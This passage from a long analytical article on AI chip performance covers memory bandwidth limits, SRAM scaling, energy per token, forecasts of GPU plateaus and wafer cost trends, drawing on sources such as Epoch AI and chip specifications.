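For models of 1 to 13 billion weights on a single A100, the predictions were off by an average of 3.4% for inference and 4.4% for training. The measurements also show that running time is a poor guide to energy use. Some A100 runs that took nearly the same time differed 6.6-fold in energy, because the slowest part of a chip sets the running time while every working part uses energy.

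### Why wires and on-chip memory lag behind logic

Smaller transistors have cut the energy used for arithmetic more than the energy used to move data. *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (kevins981, 2021), a blog summary of a paper by Google's chip designers, lists the energy savings between 45 nm and 7 nm. Energy use fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.3 for adders and 2.1 to 3.2 for multipliers, but only 1.3 to 2.4 for SRAM and less than 2 for a given length of wire. It fell by a factor of 6.3 for DRAM, because of high-bandwidth memory rather than smaller transistors.

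A wire's energy use depends mainly on its length and voltage. A centimetre of on-chip wire has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, so each change of state at 0.75 volts uses ½ × 2 × 0.75², or about 0.56 picojoules. This is close to the 0.6 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues give for crossing a chip. Smaller transistors shorten the wires between neighbouring gates, but designers fill the freed space with more gates. The 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100 are both about 840 square millimetres, so a signal travels about as far to cross either one.

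A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit. Four hold the value in a loop, and two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. Logic designers have saved space by using fewer fins (the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) in each transistor and by packing the wiring more tightly. The densest SRAM cells already used the smallest transistors available, so they had less room to shrink. Very small transistors also vary slightly from one to the next, and a cell whose transistors are badly matched can lose its value when the chip reads it.

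TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and the cells in its densest SRAM have stayed the same size for three generations. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) gives the cell areas from N5 onwards, SemiWiki gives the 7 nm figure, and Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* gives the density gains.

| TSMC process | SRAM cell (µm²) | Gain in SRAM density over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 0.027 | – |
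| N5 (5 nm) | 0.021 | – |
| N3E (3 nm) | 0.021 | 6% |
| N2 (2 nm) | 0.021 | 11% |
| A14 (planned for 2028) | under 0.017 | 28% |

SRAM density can rise even when the cells stay the same size. LaPedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, explains that TSMC gained density at 2 nm by shrinking the supporting circuits around the cells. From 5 nm to 3 nm, overall density rose much faster than SRAM density, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. The A14 process should break this pattern, since TSMC expects logic density to rise by 23% and SRAM density by slightly more.

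On-chip memory takes up too much area to replace DRAM. TSMC's *Memory* gives a density of 38.1 million bits per square millimetre for its 2 nm SRAM. At that density, a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 560 billion bits, would need about 14,700 square millimetres. That would fill nearly 18 of the largest chips, leaving no room for arithmetic.

### Why memory bandwidth has grown slowly

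Memory bandwidth is the number of data connections between a chip and its memory multiplied by the speed of each connection. Arithmetic units fill the chip's area, but the connections to high-bandwidth memory have to line its edge. When transistors shrink, more arithmetic units fit in the same area, but the edge stays the same length.

Between 2012 and 2022, the peak 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson. From the second generation of Google's TPUs to the seventh, peak speed rose 50-fold and bandwidth 12-fold. To run at full speed, the second generation needed programs that did 77 FLOP for each byte they read, and the seventh needs 312. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* uses about 300 FLOP per byte as its reference line when comparing data-centre AI chips.

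Memory makers have increased bandwidth by making data connections faster and adding more of them. The first high-bandwidth memory, introduced in 2013, had 1,024 connections per stack, each carrying 1 billion bits per second, for a total of 128 gigabytes per second. By 2023 the connections were almost ten times faster. The newest generation, HBM4, doubles their number, and its standard speed is about 2,000 gigabytes per second per stack. Bandwidth per stack has therefore grown 16-fold in 13 years, or about 24% a year. GPU designers also attach more stacks. NVIDIA's V100 had four, and its Rubin has eight.

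Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, report that Samsung demonstrated an HBM4 stack running at 3,300 gigabytes per second, which exceeds the standard. Samsung made the bottom layer on an advanced logic process, which is faster and runs at a lower voltage, and put more vertical connections through the stack. But the logic process costs more than the ones its competitors chose, and in 2025 only about half the chips from Samsung's new memory process worked.

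### One user and many users

Suppose a model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits, runs on an H100. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights for every token it generates, and its memory supplies 3,350 gigabytes per second. One user can therefore get at most

3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

Each token takes about 140 billion FLOP, two per weight. The H100 does about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations per second, enough for about 7,000 tokens. With a single user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

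In *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool, raising memory bandwidth by 10% cuts the waiting time per token by 8.8% for one user generating text with an 8-billion-weight model. Raising peak arithmetic speed by 10% does not reduce it. The tool also calculates that a 70-billion-weight model needs 2,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth to produce a token every 50 milliseconds, which is 1.4 times what an A100 supplies. At the 16 bits per weight used in that calculation, the model takes up 140 gigabytes and would not fit in an A100's 80 gigabytes of memory anyway. Two A100s would have enough memory and bandwidth.

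When a chip serves many users together, they can share each read of the weights. If 150 users shared each read, the chip could in principle give each of them 48 tokens per second and keep its arithmetic units busy. But the chip must also store data about each conversation, which it rereads for every token, and its memory limits how many conversations fit. If each conversation takes 1 gigabyte, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can fit only 10 beside the weights. Each pass then reads all 80 gigabytes, and the chip generates about 42 tokens per second per user, or 420 in total.

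Total throughput grows faster than the number of chips. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for one copy of the weights and 570 conversations. Each user still gets about 42 tokens per second, but the total is about 24,000, or 3,000 per chip, ignoring the time the chips spend communicating with each other. Even then, the arithmetic units are only about 42% busy. Adding users would not help much more, because each extra token requires reading 1 gigabyte of conversation data for 140 billion FLOP. That is 140 FLOP per byte, while the H100 needs about 300 to run at full speed.

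Energy follows the same pattern. On an A100, reading 70 gigabytes of weights takes about 7.3 joules, and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.1. The read and the arithmetic use equal energy when about 75 users share each read. Small batches (groups of requests processed together) also waste energy because the A100's matrix units work on blocks of a fixed width, and the chip fills the empty places with zeros. In the smallest batches that Karfakis and colleagues tested, the chip did up to 64 times as many operations as needed, and this padding accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used by its activity.

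They also modelled doubling the arithmetic speed or the memory bandwidth of 144 A100s generating text. With the batch size and other settings unchanged, neither upgrade saved more than 6% of the energy per token. When they chose new settings to suit the hardware, doubling the bandwidth saved 26% and doubling the arithmetic speed saved 31%. Faster arithmetic let the system serve larger batches while still giving each user at least 15 tokens per second. Extra arithmetic speed can therefore be quite valuable in a busy data centre, even though it is useless to a single user on an idle chip.

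Reading a prompt demands much less of memory than generating text. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3 needs about 100 times as many bytes per FLOP to generate text as to read prompts.

### What smaller transistors still add

*Defying Moore*, an article in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how much of a chip's speed comes from its manufacturing process. *Defying Moore* divides a program's running time into three parts. Compute-heavy work waits for arithmetic, bandwidth-heavy work waits for memory, and latency-heavy work consists of small or irregular steps that use neither fully. The overall gain is

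speedup = 1 ÷ (bandwidth share ÷ bandwidth speedup + compute share ÷ compute speedup + latency share ÷ latency speedup)

From 12 nm to 3 nm, the model assumes that 6.7 times as much arithmetic fits in the same area and runs about 2.2 times faster, which makes compute-heavy work 14.5 times faster. Memory bandwidth stays fixed, because designers can attach high-bandwidth memory to a chip on an old process as well as a new one. Latency-heavy work speeds up by some power of the extra area, and a square root gives a factor of 2.6. For large language models, the shares are 26% bandwidth, 64% compute and 10% latency:

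1 ÷ (0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

Three generations of Moore's law would traditionally have given an 8-fold gain. The same method gives a 1.45-fold gain from 7 nm to 3 nm. For a broader set of AI programs, including image and speech recognition, the gains are 2.1-fold from 12 nm and 1.3-fold from 7 nm. Most of the shortfall comes from memory. If the language model spent 26% of its time waiting for data, even infinitely fast arithmetic could make it at most about 4 times faster.

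The researchers tested their formula on two existing NVIDIA GPUs, the V100 and the newer A100. It predicted a 2.3-fold speedup for the language model BERT, and they measured 2.1. For a recommendation model, it predicted 1.8 and they measured 1.2. The formula overestimated the speedup for five of the six programs and was exact for the other.

Power use is another reason to treat 2.9 as optimistic. According to the article's figures, a 3 nm transistor uses 43% of the power of a 12 nm one, so a chip with 6.7 times as many transistors would draw almost three times as much power. It might have to run more slowly to stay cool.

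But other choices push the estimate down. The 64% compute share comes from a hypothetical 3 nm GPU, although the formula requires shares measured on the older chip. On the 12 nm V100, BERT spent 72% of its time on compute-heavy work and 25% on bandwidth-heavy work, and these shares give a 3.2-fold gain. Holding memory bandwidth fixed lowers the estimate more. If both chips had twice the bandwidth, the formula would give a gain of about 4-fold, because the 3 nm chip would spend less of its time waiting for memory.

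BERT also processes whole passages in parallel, much as a chatbot processes a prompt. If a program generating text for a few users spent 90% of its time waiting for memory and the rest on arithmetic, moving from a 12 nm chip to a 3 nm chip would make the program only about 1.1 times faster.

### Specialised chips

A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy to fetch and schedule instructions. According to Horowitz's figures, fetching and scheduling one instruction takes 20 to 40 picojoules and reading a register takes about 6, compared with 1.1 for a 16-bit multiplication. Control circuits occupy about 30% of the area of an Intel Skylake processor core and 2% of Google's second-generation TPU.

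TPUs avoid most of this overhead by using a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. *Architectures for the AI Era* (2025), a talk by Google's Norman Jouppi, describes a 256 × 256 grid that uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead of each operation more than tenfold. NVIDIA's GPUs contain similar matrix units beside their more flexible vector units. On the A100, an FP16 operation takes 0.70 picojoules in a matrix unit and 13 in a vector unit.

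*Defying Moore* examines how far specialisation can make up for an older manufacturing process. It proposes Galileo, a 12 nm chip with 2,048 simple cores. Galileo removes the large register files that GPUs use to run many threads at once, and its cores send data to the cores that will need it instead of waiting for requests. *Defying Moore* estimates that the version designed for comparison with the 7 nm A100 would be 2.5 times faster than the A100 in inference and 2.2 times faster in training, with 7 and 6 times its energy efficiency. This version would also be much smaller than the A100, at 498 square millimetres. A larger version would be 1.4 times faster than the 5 nm H100 in inference and 1.1 times faster in training, but slower at training BERT, partly because the H100 can use FP8 arithmetic.

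Nobody has built Galileo. The researchers recorded the operations that existing AI programs perform, simulated how long Galileo would take on each, and estimated its power and area with standard tools. They compared the results with measured and published speeds for NVIDIA's chips, which include time lost to inefficiencies in real software and hardware. A simulation can easily miss some of those losses, and the researchers acknowledge that software is a significant hurdle for any new design.

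Galileo also suits the programs in the test better than it would suit a large chatbot. The version that competes with the A100 has two memory stacks and 16 gigabytes, while the A100 in the comparison has five and 40 gigabytes. A 70-billion-weight model in 8 bits would need at least five Galileo chips just to hold its weights, each with less bandwidth than an A100.

Other designers have tried to specialise the memory. Chips from Cerebras and Groq originally relied entirely on SRAM, which supplies tens of terabytes per second. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon became too large to fit in it and that both companies had to add external DRAM.

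Stacking DRAM directly on top of the processor also gets around the limited room for connections along the chip's edge, because the connections can cover the chip's whole face. Karfakis and colleagues modelled this for a chip the size of the A100 with unchanged arithmetic units and a 250-watt power limit. Text generation ran 1.85 times faster than on an ordinary 400-watt A100, but training ran only 1.17 times faster, because it needs more arithmetic as well as more bandwidth. Heat is the main obstacle, since a stack has less surface for cooling than the same chips side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a lower clock speed and voltage, which would slow text generation only slightly because the arithmetic units are mostly waiting for data then.

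## How fast chips have improved and what forecasts say

Koomey's law describes how computers' energy efficiency has improved. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, and his colleagues reported in 2011 that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a roughly 80-fold increase per decade. Koomey later found that after 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, or a 14-fold increase per decade. Dennard scaling broke down during the same period.

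Koomey's law describes general-purpose computers, while Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* covers more than 180 GPUs, TPUs and similar AI processors. Most of the speeds it lists come from manufacturers' data sheets, so they are peak speeds that real programs rarely reach.

### Speed, energy and price

| Trend for AI chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip in FP16 | 36% | 2.3 years |
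| Speed per chip on AI work, since 2015 | 60% | 1.5 years |
| FLOP per joule | 40% or 29% | 2.1 or 2.7 years |
| Computation per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Computation per dollar, chips bought 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The FP16 trend comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which found a similar pace in FP32. The next three rows come from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. Most of the gap between 36% and 60% probably comes from shorter number formats and tensor cores (NVIDIA's name for its matrix units), which Rahman counts as additional improvements.

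Energy efficiency has two figures because Epoch AI's growth rate of 40% a year doesn't match its doubling time of 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year. Epoch AI also notes that NVIDIA's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), or about 32% more each year, which is closer to the slower figure. At 30% a year, chips would take about 19 to 22 years to reach the CMOS bound, instead of 14 to 17 at 40%.

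Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives the most recent price trend. It divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid. It measures performance in bit-operations, meaning operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP16 scores the same in both formats.

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The data cover only three years and one big change of chip generation, so the long-run rate could easily be outside Epoch AI's range.

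Prices also depend on who is buying. By Epoch AI's measure, Google's sixth-generation TPU gives 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but this compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners for TPUs with a market price for the H100 that includes NVIDIA's profit. If NVIDIA cut its margin, the H100's performance per dollar would rise without any change in the chip.

### Gains from shorter numbers

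According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's H100 cost six times as much at launch as its P100 did in 2016 but does 17 times as much computation per dollar. These figures imply that the H100 is about 100 times faster, which is true only if it uses FP8 and the P100 uses FP16. When both use FP16, the H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second and the P100 about 19 trillion, a ratio of 52. Computation per dollar therefore rose about 9-fold at the same precision, and halving the number of bits accounts for the other factor of two.

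The advertised speedup of Google's newest training chip, TPU 8t, needs a similar correction. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* advertises nearly three times the computing power per pod (a cluster of more than 9,000 connected chips) of the previous generation, Ironwood. But the new pod's 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second are in FP4, while Ironwood's 42.5 × 10¹⁸ are in FP8. If the new chip runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed, as most chips do, the gain at equal precision is about 1.4-fold. Google's claim of about twice the performance per watt is probably a fairer guide, because it assumes training that mixes several precisions, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

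Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink numbers below the 8 or 4 bits now in common use. Rubin can store weights in about 3 bits, but this mostly saves memory. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), each group of 512 weights shares a table of eight FP8 values, and each weight is stored as a 3-bit number that picks one of them. The chip looks up the value and then multiplies in FP8, which runs at half the speed of FP4.

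This format reduces the storage needed for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, from about 1,490 gigabytes in FP4 to about 1,090. The weights then fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six, and each GPU has less to read for every token. Someone running a large model for a few users might accept slower arithmetic in exchange for these savings, but the operator of a busy data centre might not.

Rubin can also skip two of every four intermediate values in a calculation. NVIDIA has offered a similar feature for weights since the A100, but Ibarra and colleagues say nobody used it because it required retraining the model. The new version works while the model is running, but in July 2026 they noted that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data for it. NVIDIA has since presented benchmark results close to those of the full calculation, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at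 Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Even if the results hold up for most models, skipping half the values is a one-time gain that can at most double the speed.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* tries to estimate when GPUs will stop getting faster. It uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers started with 21 features that might affect speed, removed those that were weakly related to it or didn't change steadily over time, and ended up with two, the number of cores (a GPU's basic arithmetic units) and the process size in nanometres:

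log₁₀(FLOP per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU about 1.9 times faster, and halving the process size makes it about 1.3 times faster with the same number of cores. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the data, although the number of cores alone explains 94%. It also works fairly well on the H100, which was released after the data end. The H100 has 16,896 cores and uses a 4 nm process, so the formula predicts 52 trillion FP32 operations per second. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists 67 trillion.

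The forecast extends both trends until each reaches its limit. It assumes that transistors stop shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 nm, close to the size of a silicon atom, and 3 nm. Designers can then still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors per core, down to a minimum that the researchers put somewhat above 600,000, the lowest number in their data. Once both limits are reached, GPUs in the model stop getting faster.

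The forecast comes from 1,000 runs of the calculation with different limits and growth rates. In the typical run, chips reach the first limit in about 2030 and the second in about 2033. Overall, the forecast is for performance to plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FP32 operations per second, excluding tensor cores.

Rubin does 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FP32 operations per second, so in 2026 it has already reached the lower end of the predicted range. It is 6.7 times as fast as the A100 from 2020, so speed has doubled every 2.2 years on average, somewhat faster than the 2.7 years in the forecast. Most of that gain came by 2022, with the H100. Speed has only doubled since then, and NVIDIA achieved that by putting two large chips in one package, starting with Blackwell. Each of Rubin's two chips does about 6.5 × 10¹³ FP32 operations per second, almost the same as the H100.

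By this measure, GPUs may have plateaued earlier than forecast, but the cause is a change in design rather than the size of atoms. NVIDIA has used the extra transistors mainly for tensor cores, which do most of the computation in AI programs. Rubin's tensor cores do 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second, 135 times its ordinary FP32 speed. The forecast may therefore be roughly right about FP32 but of little use for predicting the speed of AI programs.

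Process size is another weakness of the forecast, whose typical limit is about 1.5 nm. TSMC's A14 process, nominally 1.4 nm, would pass that limit in 2028. But node names no longer describe real sizes, so manufacturers can keep choosing smaller numbers. Epoch AI found that process size and the smallest part of a transistor had historically shrunk together, but they may not continue to.

A second version of the forecast, for the median GPU, puts the plateau at 3 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, higher than the plateau for the best GPUs. The median GPU has improved faster, doubling in speed every 2.3 years, so its trend line eventually overtakes the one for the best GPUs. Epoch AI recognises that this makes no sense and trusts the forecast for top GPUs more.

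The forecast also leaves out chips stacked in three dimensions and does not model heat explicitly. Other forecasts that Epoch AI cites are more optimistic in some respects. Intel expected 10¹⁵ operations per second by about 2030, and one analyst estimated that manufacturers could still pack 20 to 100 times as many transistors into the same area.

### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who studies how to run models with fewer bits, writes in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". He attributes the gains since then to features that designers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. He argues that any further change will either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use more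 memory.

He expects improvements in how GPUs work together in a rack to run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". The essay gives no prices or speeds to support the 2018 date, but readers can check it against the specifications of successive chips. Speeds are in 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Chip | Price | Power (watts) | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
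|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | $5,700 | 250 | 0.019 | – | – | 0.7 |
| V100 (2017) | about $10,000 | 300 | 0.125 | – | – | 0.9 |
| A100 (2020) | about $12,000 | 400 | 0.31 | – | – | 2.0 |
| H100 (2022) | $30,000 | 700 | 0.99 | 2.0 | – | 3.35 |
| B200 (2024) | about $35,000 | 1,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 8 |
| GB300 (2025) | $35,000–42,000 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Rubin (2026) | about $55,000 | 1,800–2,300 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19.2 |
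| Google Ironwood (2025) | – | – | 2.3 | 4.6 | – | 7.4 |
| Google TPU 8t (announced 2026) | – | – | – | – | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| Google TPU 8i (announced 2026) | – | – | – | – | 10.1 | 8.6 |

The specifications for Blackwell chips come from Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, and the cloud company Verda. Those for the eighth-generation TPUs come from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. The prices are rougher and are not adjusted for inflation. The A100 and B200 prices and the higher GB300 price are derived from Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figures. The Rubin price and the lower GB300 price are Morgan Stanley estimates from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*.

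The table contradicts the claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018. The V100, the leading AI chip that year, did about 12 billion FP16 operations per second per dollar of its price. The B200 does about 64 billion and Rubin about 73 billion, roughly six times the V100's figure. The V100's price would have to be about six times too high to erase this gain. Dettmers's list can't explain the gain, because the V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, and the later features on the list don't raise peak FP16 speed.

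He is closer to the truth about the most recent generation. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 in FP16 but costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that, including electricity and the data centre, Rubin costs its owner $3.57 per hour and the GB300 $2.36, a ratio of 1.5, so FP16 speed per dollar has hardly changed. Energy efficiency has not improved either. The B200 does 2.25 trillion FP16 operations per joule, while Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 trillion depending on its power setting.

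His argument is strongest for ordinary FP32 arithmetic, where speed per dollar has risen only about 1.5-fold since the V100. The V100 also supports his point about one-off features. Tensor cores made it more than six times as fast as the P100 in FP16, and NVIDIA has not found another change that gives as large a speedup at the same precision.

In FP8, however, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB300 for about 1.5 times the hourly cost. Both chips are doing FP8 operations, so this gain did not come from using fewer bits, but it may still be hard to repeat. Earlier GPUs did twice as many FP8 operations as FP16 operations, while Rubin does 4.4 times as many. An 8-bit multiplier needs only about a quarter of the circuitry of a 16-bit one, so NVIDIA has probably now gained most of what shorter multiplications can offer.

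Memory has also improved more than Dettmers's list suggests. Dettmers lists high-bandwidth memory as a one-off feature, but manufacturers have made it faster several times since the V100. Bandwidth per dollar barely rose from the V100 to the H100, then tripled from the H100 to Rubin. Rubin has 2.4 times the GB300's memory bandwidth and 2.3 times its FP4 speed, so memory has kept up with arithmetic in this generation. NVIDIA had originally promised 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported in January 2026, but it now lists 19.2.

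Google's TPU 8t, by contrast, has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than Ironwood. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* attributes this to slower memory that is cheaper and easier to make. TPU 8i, the version for running models, has more bandwidth but can do less arithmetic. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* claims that it delivers 80% more performance per dollar when serving large mixture-of-experts models with short waiting times. Google still lists both chips as coming soon.

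### Gains from whole racks

A modern AI rack links dozens of GPUs closely enough to run one model together. NVIDIA advertises ten times as many tokens per megawatt for a Rubin rack as for a Blackwell rack. Ibarra and colleagues traced a similar tenfold figure, from the cloud company CoreWeave, to a comparison with a Blackwell rack running 2025 software. Software improvements have since made Blackwell racks faster.

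Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell GB300 rack running July 2026 software when each user received up to 100 tokens per second. The advantage grew to about four times at 200 tokens per second per user, where the Blackwell rack can serve far fewer users at once. The Rubin figures come from CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production rack running an older model, DeepSeek R1, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them.

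These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the rack. Both racks contain 72 GPUs, and Rubin's faster memory would speed up text generation even without better connections between the GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar gap across the industry in November 2026. The capacity of AI chips to run agents (models that work through long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, the areas where Dettmers expected the last gains. Those gains had not run out by late 2026, but his forecast extends to 2027.

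### Earlier predictions of the end

People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. In 1999 Paul Packan, an engineer at Intel, wrote in *Science* that several problems in making transistors smaller had no known solutions. One problem was the leaky insulating layer under the gate, which manufacturers redesigned in 2007. In the early 2000s the physicist Laszlo Kish warned that thermal noise could abruptly end Moore's law within six to eight years. Moore's law continued, although clock speeds stopped rising at about that time.

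Some warnings were correct, such as Dennard and colleagues' 1974 warning about leakage. The false alarms were mostly about how many transistors would fit on a chip, a limit engineers could get around by changing the transistor's materials or shape. No such change has restored the steady fall in voltage.

Past false alarms about the end of transistor shrinking give some reason to doubt predictions that it will stop by a particular date. They are much weaker evidence that speed per dollar or per joule will keep rising, because growth in both slowed even while manufacturers were still fitting more transistors on a chip.

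Trend lines also depend heavily on which chips they start and end with. From the P100 to the B200, FP16 operations per joule rose by about 53% a year. From the V100, released a year after the P100, to the B200, the rate is 27%, because the V100 already had tensor cores. From the V100 to Rubin, it is between 17% and 20%. Each rate is a correct summary of NVIDIA's data sheets, but over ten years the fastest would give a 70-fold improvement and the slowest less than 5-fold.

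Extrapolation is safest for the next generation or two, which manufacturers are already designing. NVIDIA's planned successor to its Rubin GPU architecture, Feynman, will stack chips on top of each other, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Epoch AI's plateau forecast excludes stacked designs, so Feynman's speed at a fixed precision will help show how much chips can still improve with designs the forecast leaves out.

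## The cost of fabrication and the supply of electricity

Physical limits still allow better chips, but building and running them takes money and time. Most figures on both come from companies, market analysts and official agencies. Many prices are estimates or leaks because chip makers keep their contracts secret.

### How a factory makes a chip

A chip factory builds dozens of patterned layers on a wafer, a disc of pure silicon 300 millimetres across. To pattern each layer, a lithography machine projects a shrunken image of the design onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemicals wash part of the coating away. Other machines then etch the exposed areas or add new material. Repeating this for every layer takes several months.

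Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres and need several exposures for the finest layers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, and each costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to MarketBeat's *TSMC’s Price Hikes Could Show Which AI Chip Stocks Have Real Pricing*.

One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, is close to that maximum. The newest extreme ultraviolet machines print finer lines but cover only half the area per exposure. A designer who wants more silicon in one GPU therefore has to join several chips together, as NVIDIA did with Blackwell and Rubin.

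Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a large chip is more likely to catch one:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × chip area)

With one defect per 10 square centimetres, about 90% of chips measuring 1 square centimetre would have no defects, but only 44% of chips the size of the H100 would. NVIDIA can still sell many of the faulty H100s because each chip has 144 blocks of cores and is sold with only 132 switched on.

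### Does the cost per transistor still fall?

Transistors used to get cheaper as they shrank, because the number on a wafer grew faster than the wafer's price. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated in 2020 that TSMC charged about $9,300 for a 7 nm wafer and $17,000 for a 5 nm one. MarketBeat puts a 2 nm wafer at roughly $30,000, 50% more than a 3 nm one, which implies about $20,000 for 3 nm. The table compares these prices with TSMC's own density figures.

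| Step | Wafer price | Transistors per unit area | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm to 5 nm | 1.8 times higher | 1.8 times more | about the same |
| 5 nm to 3 nm | 1.2 times higher | 1.3 to 1.6 times more | 10–25% lower |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | 1.5 times higher | 1.15 times more | 30% higher |

The second row gives a range because arithmetic circuits shrank far more than on-chip memory. The saving in that row may already have shrunk. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported in June that TSMC's 3 nm price would rise 15% in the second half of the year, which would wipe out the saving for a chip that mixes arithmetic and memory. TSMC expects A14 to increase logic density by 23%, so an A14 wafer would have to cost less than about $37,000 for its transistors to be cheaper than those at 2 nm.

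These are prices, though, and part of the increase reflects a shortage of wafers rather than the cost of making them. TechNode reports that TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in the second quarter of 2026 and still could not meet demand. In 2027 TSMC plans to charge 5% to 10% more for all its processes, and another 10% to 15% for high-performance chips ordered beyond a customer's existing commitment. Barchart's *Taiwan Semi Is Raising Wafer Manufacturing Prices* reports that the increases are meant to cover materials, equipment and factories abroad. By November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) was reporting rises of up to 20% and that some customers might pay in advance.

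Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, plans to charge only $18,500 to $21,500 for a 2 nm wafer, according to a Russian news report, *Кремниевые пластины TSMC дорожают, а японцы из Rapidus хотят переманить клиентов* (2026). At $20,000 per wafer, a 2 nm transistor would cost about 13% less than a 3 nm transistor from TSMC. But Rapidus has not yet shown that it can make these chips in volume, and it may well sell at a loss to win customers.

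Part of a wafer's cost is the cost of building the factory. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2023 that a factory making 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $20 billion for 3 nm and $28 billion for 2 nm. Spread over five years of full production, or 3 million wafers, that comes to about $6,700 per 3 nm wafer and $9,300 per 2 nm wafer. The factory would account for nearly a third of TSMC's 2 nm wafer price, and that share would double if the factory ran at half capacity.

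Transistors account for only a small part of the price of an AI chip. About 63 chips the size of the H100 fit on a wafer, so at $20,000 per wafer, each uses about $320 of 3 nm silicon. Rubin contains two chips of roughly that size. Even if half of all such chips failed, the silicon would cost about $1,300, or 2% of Rubin's estimated price of $55,000. If wafers cost 50% more, that would add only about $600. Phone makers have more reason to stay on older processes because their products are cheaper.

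### Packaging and memory

The rest of the price covers memory, packaging, testing, chip design, and profit. Most AI chips use TSMC's Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate packaging, which places the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a slab with wiring fine enough for thousands of connections between them. MarketBeat calls packaging the true bottleneck in the supply of AI chips and reports that NVIDIA has reserved about 60% of the new capacity for 2026 and 2027.

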